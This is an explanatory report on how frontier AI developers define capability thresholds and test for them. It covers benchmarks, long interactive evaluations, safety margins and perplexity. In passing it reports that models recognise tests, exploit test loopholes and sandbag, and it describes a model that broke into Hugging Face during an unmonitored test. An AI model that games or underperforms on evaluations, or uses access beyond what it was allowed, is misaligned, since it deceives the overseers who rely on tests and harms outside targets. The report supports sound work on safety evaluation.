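# Long interactive evaluations as capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

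## What a capability threshold is and which tests it relies on

A capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards, restrict a release or stop. Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

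### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A developer starts from a harm it fears and works out which capability would let someone, or the model itself, cause it. It then picks tests for that capability, decides what evidence will count, and ties safeguards to the result. The threshold concerns what the model can actually do, while the trigger is the evidence that makes the developer act. Tests can produce that evidence for a model that lacks the capability, or miss the capability in a model that has it.

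For biological weapons, the harm is a deliberately spread disease. One route to that harm, which developers call a threat model, is that people with some scientific training but no experience of weapons work might succeed with a model's guidance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists several tests that Anthropic used to find out whether its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could provide such guidance. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, checked how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The corresponding safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model writes back, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the files that hold the trained model.

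METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies for that survey. The dangers the companies named most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks (all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA). Eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. This gap is odd, because a threshold means little if the test understates what the model can do.

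The companies also differ on how mechanical the trigger should be. METR identifies xAI and Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave room for judgement while the science is still developing. A numerical trigger lets outsiders check whether the company acted when it said it would, but a high score will set it off even if the test is poor.

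### The vocabulary of testing

Tests come in two broad kinds. A static benchmark, like a written driving test, is a fixed set of questions that the model answers once each and the tester grades against a key. In a long interactive evaluation, which is closer to a road test, the model acts over many steps in an environment that changes in response. The environment might be a simulated company network to break into, a research problem with real code to run, or a strategy game.

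A run is one complete attempt at a test. In a driving test, for example, a run is a single drive out from the test centre and back. A learner who passes on Tuesday might have failed on the same route on Thursday, so one run is seldom enough to judge ability.

The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, memory, instructions and limits on time or tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes). A poor harness can make a capable model score badly, and it would be a mistake to blame the model for that score. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it practice beforehand and adjusting the harness to suit it.

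A trace is the full record of what the model wrote and did during a run. Evaluators can use it to tell whether the model did the task as intended or took a shortcut.

Ruling out a capability means showing, with stated confidence, that the model lacks it. A doctor can rule out a broken wrist only if the X-ray is clear and the machine was good enough to have shown a break. Similarly, a model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, because the test was the wrong one, or because the harness limited its performance.

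In practice, the effect of a capability threshold depends heavily on what a developer does when it can't rule out that a model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before its finding on Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was that capable, but it acted because it could no longer show that Astra wasn't.

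Anthropic had run into a similar difficulty in February with a threshold for the automation of AI research. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote on its policy page that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved assessments more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy at the time required one only for models that crossed the threshold.

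### How the frameworks developed, and which versions apply

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. Its core was a set of "if-then" commitments, as Anthropic (2026) later described them in announcing the policy's third version. If a model exceeded a given capability, then the company would bring in a stricter package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. And if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause, a promise that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts in its history of the policy. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.)

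OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a "living document" dated 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

All three early frameworks have since changed. Google DeepMind's was at Version 3.0 in METR's December 2025 survey. OpenAI's latest published version is Version 2, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates to 15 April 2025. Under Version 2, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

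In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some of the new practice. Models go through three stages (research, use by employees, and release outside the company), with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

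Anthropic has moved further from its original policy. It revised the policy in October 2024 and twice in spring 2025, then rewrote it completely in February 2026. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

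In rewriting its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also changed the role of tests. The company admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead asks for "a strong case for safety", made by analysis and argument. This leaves room for better tests as they appear, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to apply. Anthropic concedes this, noting that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

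### Laws that refer to frameworks

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but several laws now give them some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The duty to comply matters most here because a company can break the law by ignoring its own thresholds.

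The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and an accompanying Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet them. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's present level.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

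A developer's legal compliance document may be separate from its safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Readers may therefore need one document to check whether a developer kept its own commitments and another to check whether it obeyed the law.

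Anthropic's policy also provides for independent experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with little or nothing redacted. But self-regulation was still the norm in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

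### How much weight the tests carry

The same report shows that test results already affect releases. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that the models would give such help.

Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But the results are only weak evidence that the risk is high, because answering questions correctly doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that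 more powerful models are available by the time they end.

A developer that is unsure whether its models have passed a threshold can still add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic found that it could not persuade other companies or governments to act too, because its uncertainty weakened its case.

Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They worry that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. Loopholes can also make a model look more capable than it is, because it can earn a high score without doing the task.

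Some thresholds may be met without a test of any particular model. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met, roughly, when AI progress runs at twice its normal pace and automation is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with access to unpublished data agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's filings, reports that METR used the private version of the risk report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the factor of two. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

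On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. The next day, the company stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall rate of progress. Outsiders have not seen enough of the evidence behind the forecast to check it.

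Long interactive evaluations seem to give firmer evidence than tests of knowledge, at least for capabilities that a tester can stage, because a model that breaks into a realistic network has done something close to a real attack. But either result needs further support before a developer can base a release decision on it. If the model succeeds, the developer needs reason to think that it would also succeed against real targets. If it fails, the developer has to show that a capable model would have succeeded, and that the failure wasn't caused by a poor harness, too few runs or the model recognising the test.

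## Writing a threshold that a test can decide

A developer has to define a dangerous capability before anyone can test for it, and the wording limits what a test can show. For biological weapons, the threshold could be "significantly helps a novice make a weapon" or "answers 70% of these biology questions correctly". A tester can check the second in an afternoon, but the first is closer to the harm the developer is worried about.

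### The thresholds side by side

The table below gives thresholds from six developers, shortened but close to the original meaning. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy. The rest come from METR's December 2025 comparison, which quotes the frameworks directly. OpenAI's wording still applies. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Meta has published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, so their rows show the wording just before those updates.

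| Developer and capability | Wording, shortened | Named test | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None | Anthropic's judgement, argued in a risk report | Classifiers, access controls and security at least as strong as today's |
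| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None | Anthropic's judgement, argued in a risk report | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly through automation | None | Anthropic's judgement, or a doubling that it observes or expects | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, risk reports with outside review |
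| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | None | OpenAI's judgement, from tests and expert assessment | Safeguards before release, security controls during development |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None | OpenAI's judgement, from tests and expert assessment | Safeguards during development too |
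| Google DeepMind: AI research | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | None | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment | Security and deployment safeguards |
| Meta: cybersecurity | Breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish, cheaply or quickly | None | Meta's judgement of how far the model uniquely enables the attack | Stop development if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk |
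| xAI: biology and chemistry | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | A private question set made with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | A rate of 1 in 20 or more | Model fails xAI's criterion for release |
| xAI: loss of control | Must be dishonest less than half the time | MASK, which checks whether a model lies under pressure | A rate of one half or more | Model fails xAI's criterion for release |
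| Magic: cybersecurity | Cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, among other conditions | None in the wording | Tests that Magic promised to develop | Strong safeguards |

None of these thresholds uses a long interactive test or a game score as its trigger. xAI comes closest in its approach to cyberattacks, where it cites outside assessments on realistic tasks that required a model to find many weaknesses and exploit them in sequence. xAI's models did worse than a human professional, so the company relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent misuse, but it set no score at which it would take further measures.

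Some frameworks use wording that a long test could address. Microsoft's High level for autonomy covers general tasks that would take a person several days, and Meta's earlier framework mentioned finding software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more. Both resemble a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. But neither company gives the success rate, so a tester couldn't say whether a model that finishes a three-day task once in five attempts has reached Microsoft's High level.

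OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy, the ability that long tests measure most directly. Its 2025 framework lists "Long-range Autonomy" as a research category, meaning an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for a threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests. OpenAI can therefore use a long interactive test as evidence, but outsiders can't learn from the framework which result would count.

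### Numbers and descriptions

A numerical threshold is easy to check but harder to interpret. If xAI reports that its model answered 8% of the restricted questions, anyone can see that it failed. But that figure measures how often the model is willing to answer, so it reflects the safeguards more than the underlying ability. Two models with the same knowledge of biology could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one refuses more often.

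A developer can also train for such a number by teaching a model to decline the kinds of question in the set. The score would improve even if a determined user could still get the same help by rephrasing. A precise threshold can also be lenient. Under xAI's honesty criterion, a model that lies in 49% of the test's pressured conversations is acceptable.

Tests also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic's early policy relied on tests specified in advance, an approach it abandoned in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before a model was dangerous. Its best tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but without advance approval, a company can look at early results and then choose tests that its model fails.

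Descriptions last longer because they describe something close to the harm itself. "Automates end-to-end attacks on reasonably hardened targets" will mean roughly the same thing in three years, whatever tests exist by then. But two competent evaluators could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a target was "reasonably" hardened, and most of the descriptions in the table depend on a similarly vague word.

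A threshold can contain numbers without naming a test. One of Magic's conditions is that a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The figures describe an attacker, so the condition relates to real danger. But to check it directly, a tester would have to stage something like a three-month attack with a million-dollar budget. Any shorter test would need an argument connecting its score to the condition.

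A threshold based on how much a model "helps" needs a baseline for comparison, and this is one part of the description that a developer can easily specify. For known biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for AI research, with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon instead asks what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline changes over time. If public tools improve, a new model adds less to them, and the threshold could become harder to reach even as the total danger grows.

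It seems best to combine the two forms. The developer keeps the description as the threshold and, before each round of testing, writes down the test and the score that would make it treat the threshold as reached. The developer can then replace a test that has become too easy for models without changing what it has promised to prevent.

### From a threat to something measurable

Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. Meta starts with the outcome. In its earlier framework, one outcome was automatically breaking into a company network that had the best standard protections, and one scenario was an attacker stealing the company's critical secrets or holding the company to ransom.

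Meta then listed what the attacker would have to do: get into the network, gain higher privileges, move between machines, find the sensitive data and get it out. This list is close to a test specification. The next task is to find which of these steps stops attackers today, because a model that helps only with the easy ones changes little. Anthropic includes this kind of bottleneck in its threshold for novel weapons, treating scarce human expertise as the main barrier.

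The bottleneck depends on who the attacker is. A model that can do every step of an attack except gaining higher privileges may be of little use to an amateur who can't do that step either, but very useful to a professional who can. A test that gives the model no human help measures the risk from amateurs, or from the model acting alone. If the model fails, that is much weaker evidence about what a professional could do with it.

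The developer then has to decide how to turn the scenario into a score. This means choosing how well defended the test network should be, what tools and budget the model gets, what counts as success, and how often the model must succeed. An attacker who can easily try a hundred times may need only one success, so a 5% success rate could be enough to meet the threshold. If a failed attempt would reveal the attack, a much higher rate might be appropriate. Before the results come in, the developer should also decide what action will follow from the score.

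### A worked example: automated AI research

Anthropic treats AI research as a threshold in its own right, partly because AI systems could take over the work of improving AI and speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. Models that do research would speed up progress, which would lead to better models that speed it up further. A developer could look for a sign at any stage of this process.

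In 2025 Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. A tester could stage something close to this, but a model might do a junior employee's tasks without speeding up the field much. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic instead asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This threshold is closer to the harm but harder to test, since nobody can give a model a year of AI progress as a task.

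Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026, and the threshold is now met if either of two conditions holds. The replacement condition holds if the models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration condition holds if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling in the pace of AI progress described earlier.

"Double the rate" has an exact meaning. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress at double speed fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally, if a normal year multiplies capability by *g*, a year at *k* times the speed multiplies it by *g* to the power *k*. In this example, the speed-up of 1.97 that Zinner reported would mean a gain of about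 76-fold. That is below the 81-fold threshold, but no one measures AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart with confidence.

Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually good release can't set the baseline. Faster progress due to more staff or more computing does not count.

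The July revision covers a harder case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, perhaps because computing had become scarce, and AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace, but the overall rate would look unchanged. Anthropic decided this doesn't meet the threshold, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The choice fits the threshold's stated purpose of catching the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also means that models could be doing much of the research before the threshold applies.

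Long research tasks help with only part of this. If a model with good tools repeatedly fails week-long projects that Anthropic's researchers routinely finish, Anthropic can rule out full replacement. Success would prove less, because researchers also choose which problems to work on, and a test includes only work that someone could set as a task. Ruling out replacement also doesn't rule out acceleration, since models could double the pace of progress while people still did part of the work. Anthropic can't detect that just by measuring how much faster its staff work with AI because, as it points out, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Deciding whether the acceleration condition is met depends mostly on trends across many models and an estimate of what caused them.

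OpenAI's Critical level for the same danger can be met by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, and a long research test could provide evidence of one before any acceleration happened. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is better evidence of the harm itself, but OpenAI could confirm it only after months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed, although outsiders then have to judge a forecast.

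### The safety margin and the interval between tests

Developers test models at intervals, and models improve between tests. If the trigger is set exactly at the dangerous level, a model could score just below it on one test and be well above it before the next. The trigger therefore has to be set below the dangerous level, with a safety margin that covers this growth plus any amount by which the test understates what the model can do.

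Anthropic's early policy set the margin at a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose a developer retests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. A model that just passes could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4). That remaining factor has to cover everything else that might go wrong, including poor elicitation.

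Retesting on fixed dates is riskier than retesting after a fixed amount of growth. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, the rise over six months is threefold, well inside a sixfold buffer. If progress doubled in speed, the rise would be ninefold, and a model could exceed the buffer between two tests. A rule to retest after a fourfold rise would prevent this, because the next test would come in a little under four months.

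The same reasoning applies to a long interactive test. Suppose a developer thinks that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and that this time horizon doubles every four months. If tests are six months apart, the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between them, so the trigger should be roughly 14 hours. Long tests need wider margins than quick ones because they take longer to run and analyse. If this takes two months, the gap becomes eight months, the horizon could grow fourfold, and the trigger should be 10 hours. If the harness is also weak enough that the measured horizon might be only half the true one, the trigger should be 5 hours.

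In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that testing every three months forced its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It kept the limit of a fourfold rise in effective compute between assessments. Both changes are understandable, but together they allowed more growth between tests with no fixed margin to cover it.

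Version 3.4 has no numerical margin either. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also adds one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. So the interval between assessments now depends partly on Anthropic noticing that a model has become significantly more capable or risky, which the assessments are partly meant to detect.

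Google DeepMind uses an earlier warning level instead of a numerical buffer. In a note added to its announcement of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels" for certain dangers from 17 April 2026. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. This gives the company time to prepare, but it doesn't settle how far apart the two levels should be.

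### Why Anthropic loosened its policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because of the uncertainty it had encountered in its biology tests. It wrote that pre-set capability levels in general had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is currently not possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy and changed its promises instead.

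Anthropic has replaced its old promise to pause with two narrower commitments, which apply when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. If a competitor is close behind and careless, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

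Critics answer that wording this flexible binds nobody. Anthropic writes the thresholds, judges whether its models meet them, and decides whether its evidence about competitors is clear or strong enough. It can also revise the wording as its models get closer, and it revised the automated research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0 appeared. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. The earlier version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but requires that the model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. The first change makes the threshold easier to reach and the second makes it harder, so it would be unfair to call the revision a simple retreat. But a model could meet one version of the threshold and not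 the other without any change in its capabilities.

Anthropic replies, in part, that rigid lists of controls had not worked and that an argument for safety can account for evidence nobody foresaw. It also points to outside checks. It publishes every revision with a change log, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, approves the choice of external reviewers and can ask for a review. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether it is good enough.

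The critics seem right about the thresholds but wrong about the policy as a whole, because an outsider can check whether Anthropic published a risk report on time or got an external review when its own rules required one. Anthropic also plans to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures, but that review will not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were correct. The policy requires Anthropic to explain itself publicly but does much less to constrain what it concludes about a model.

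### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in July 2026. During a test, before any decision about release, one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

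That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Press reports called this a rewrite. OpenAI had already begun requiring monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. A comparison with a known model is easier to apply than a phrase such as "reasonably hardened", because a developer can give both models the same tests. But its usefulness depends on the choice of reference model, and OpenAI had misjudged a model's abilities only weeks before.

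OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by late November 2026. It applied the existing Critical wording to Astra on 1 September. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it announced no new version in its November account of them. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For now, anyone judging an OpenAI release has to use the 2025 wording and the newer practices that OpenAI has described in separate posts.

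## Choosing between question sets and long interactive tests

Few thresholds specify a test, so developers usually have to choose one, and the right choice depends on what they hope to show. A question set can give good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but it can seldom show that the model has one, because an attacker would need the model to do more than answer questions.

### Why failing can be more informative than passing

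Causing serious harm usually takes a series of steps. A model that lacks a required skill will fail at the step that needs it, however good it is at everything else, but a model that has the skill may still fail at another step.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could coach a novice through months of laboratory work. Novices make mistakes, so a coach has to work out what went wrong. The developer writes 200 questions that each describe a failed experiment and ask for the cause. A model that does no better than guessing would be a poor coach. Even one that gets 95% right might not be a good one, because each question describes the failure clearly, while a real novice might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

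Failing the question set can shift a developer's estimate of the model's ability more than passing it does. As a hypothetical example, suppose the developer initially sees a 20% chance that the model could coach a novice. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass the question set 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a failure lowers the 20% to about 3%, while a pass raises it only to about 28%.

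Static benchmarks lose even this use when they saturate, meaning that models score near the maximum. If models that couldn't coach a novice pass 95% of the time, and so do models that could, neither a pass nor a fail changes the developer's estimate. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. Some of the rise in scores comes from test questions leaking into training data, which lets a model pass from memory. A pass on Anthropic's quick biology tests already provides little information.

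A model's failure can also mislead. An attacker may not need the model to have the tested skill, because they can avoid the step that requires it or have a colleague who can do it. Or the model may have performed below its ability, perhaps deliberately. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, among the weaknesses of static tests.

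OpenAI's *gpt oss* explains that the company gave its open model gpt-oss-120b further training in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and then tested it. This was meant to make a failure more convincing. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in either area. That result is much better evidence than a failure by the ordinary model, but it depends on OpenAI having trained the model about as well as a real attacker could.

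### The case for cheap, fixed tests

Question sets are quick to run and give large samples. If a model answers half of 400 independent questions correctly, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Running a long test 400 times at $1,000 per run would cost $400,000.

A developer can also rerun a question set with the same questions and settings, so a higher score has to come from the model and not from a change to a website used in the test. The developer can even run the questions on a a half-trained model that can't yet use tools well enough to attempt a long task, which leaves time to prepare safeguards before training ends.

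Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to decide when to run trials with people. They want developers to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with conventional tools. Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model, so the researchers would use trial results from older models to fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. If the predicted uplift for a new model passed a preset level, the developer would run a new trial.

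This seems sensible, but so far there are few good trials to fit such a model to. It would also stop working once the benchmarks saturated, since models with nearly identical scores would get nearly identical forecasts.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI has proposed industry-wide thresholds that would be based partly on an even simpler measure, perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models.

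A language model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose that the three tokens that actually came next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together these give 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

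log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Lower values are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. Developers try to reduce log-perplexity in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a portion of the company's code that it keeps out of training. The third column below gives these scores as perplexity, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

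| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | under 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
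| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal also leaves open who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone.

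Perplexity is attractive because it goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark, and a developer can measure it without knowing in advance which danger to look for. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits, in a comment quoted in thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

One of the four weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because the companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. They also divide text into tokens differently, and Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower its model's perplexity just by changing the token vocabulary. Companies can solve part of this problem by cooperating. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data with the same tokens and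 reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He associates capabilities with scores after the fact, and says nobody could have known beforehand that they would appear at those scores. OpenAI could not have determined from a log-perplexity of 0.76 whether its model could break into a power company.

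Perplexity's most serious weakness as a safety limit is that it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

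Finally, some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near this floor to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

Perplexity therefore can't show whether a model has a particular capability. But it could help a developer decide when to retest, a purpose for which Anthropic's early policy used effective compute. A rule might require a full set of long tests whenever log-perplexity falls by a fixed amount, and also after any major change to later training.

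### What long tests add

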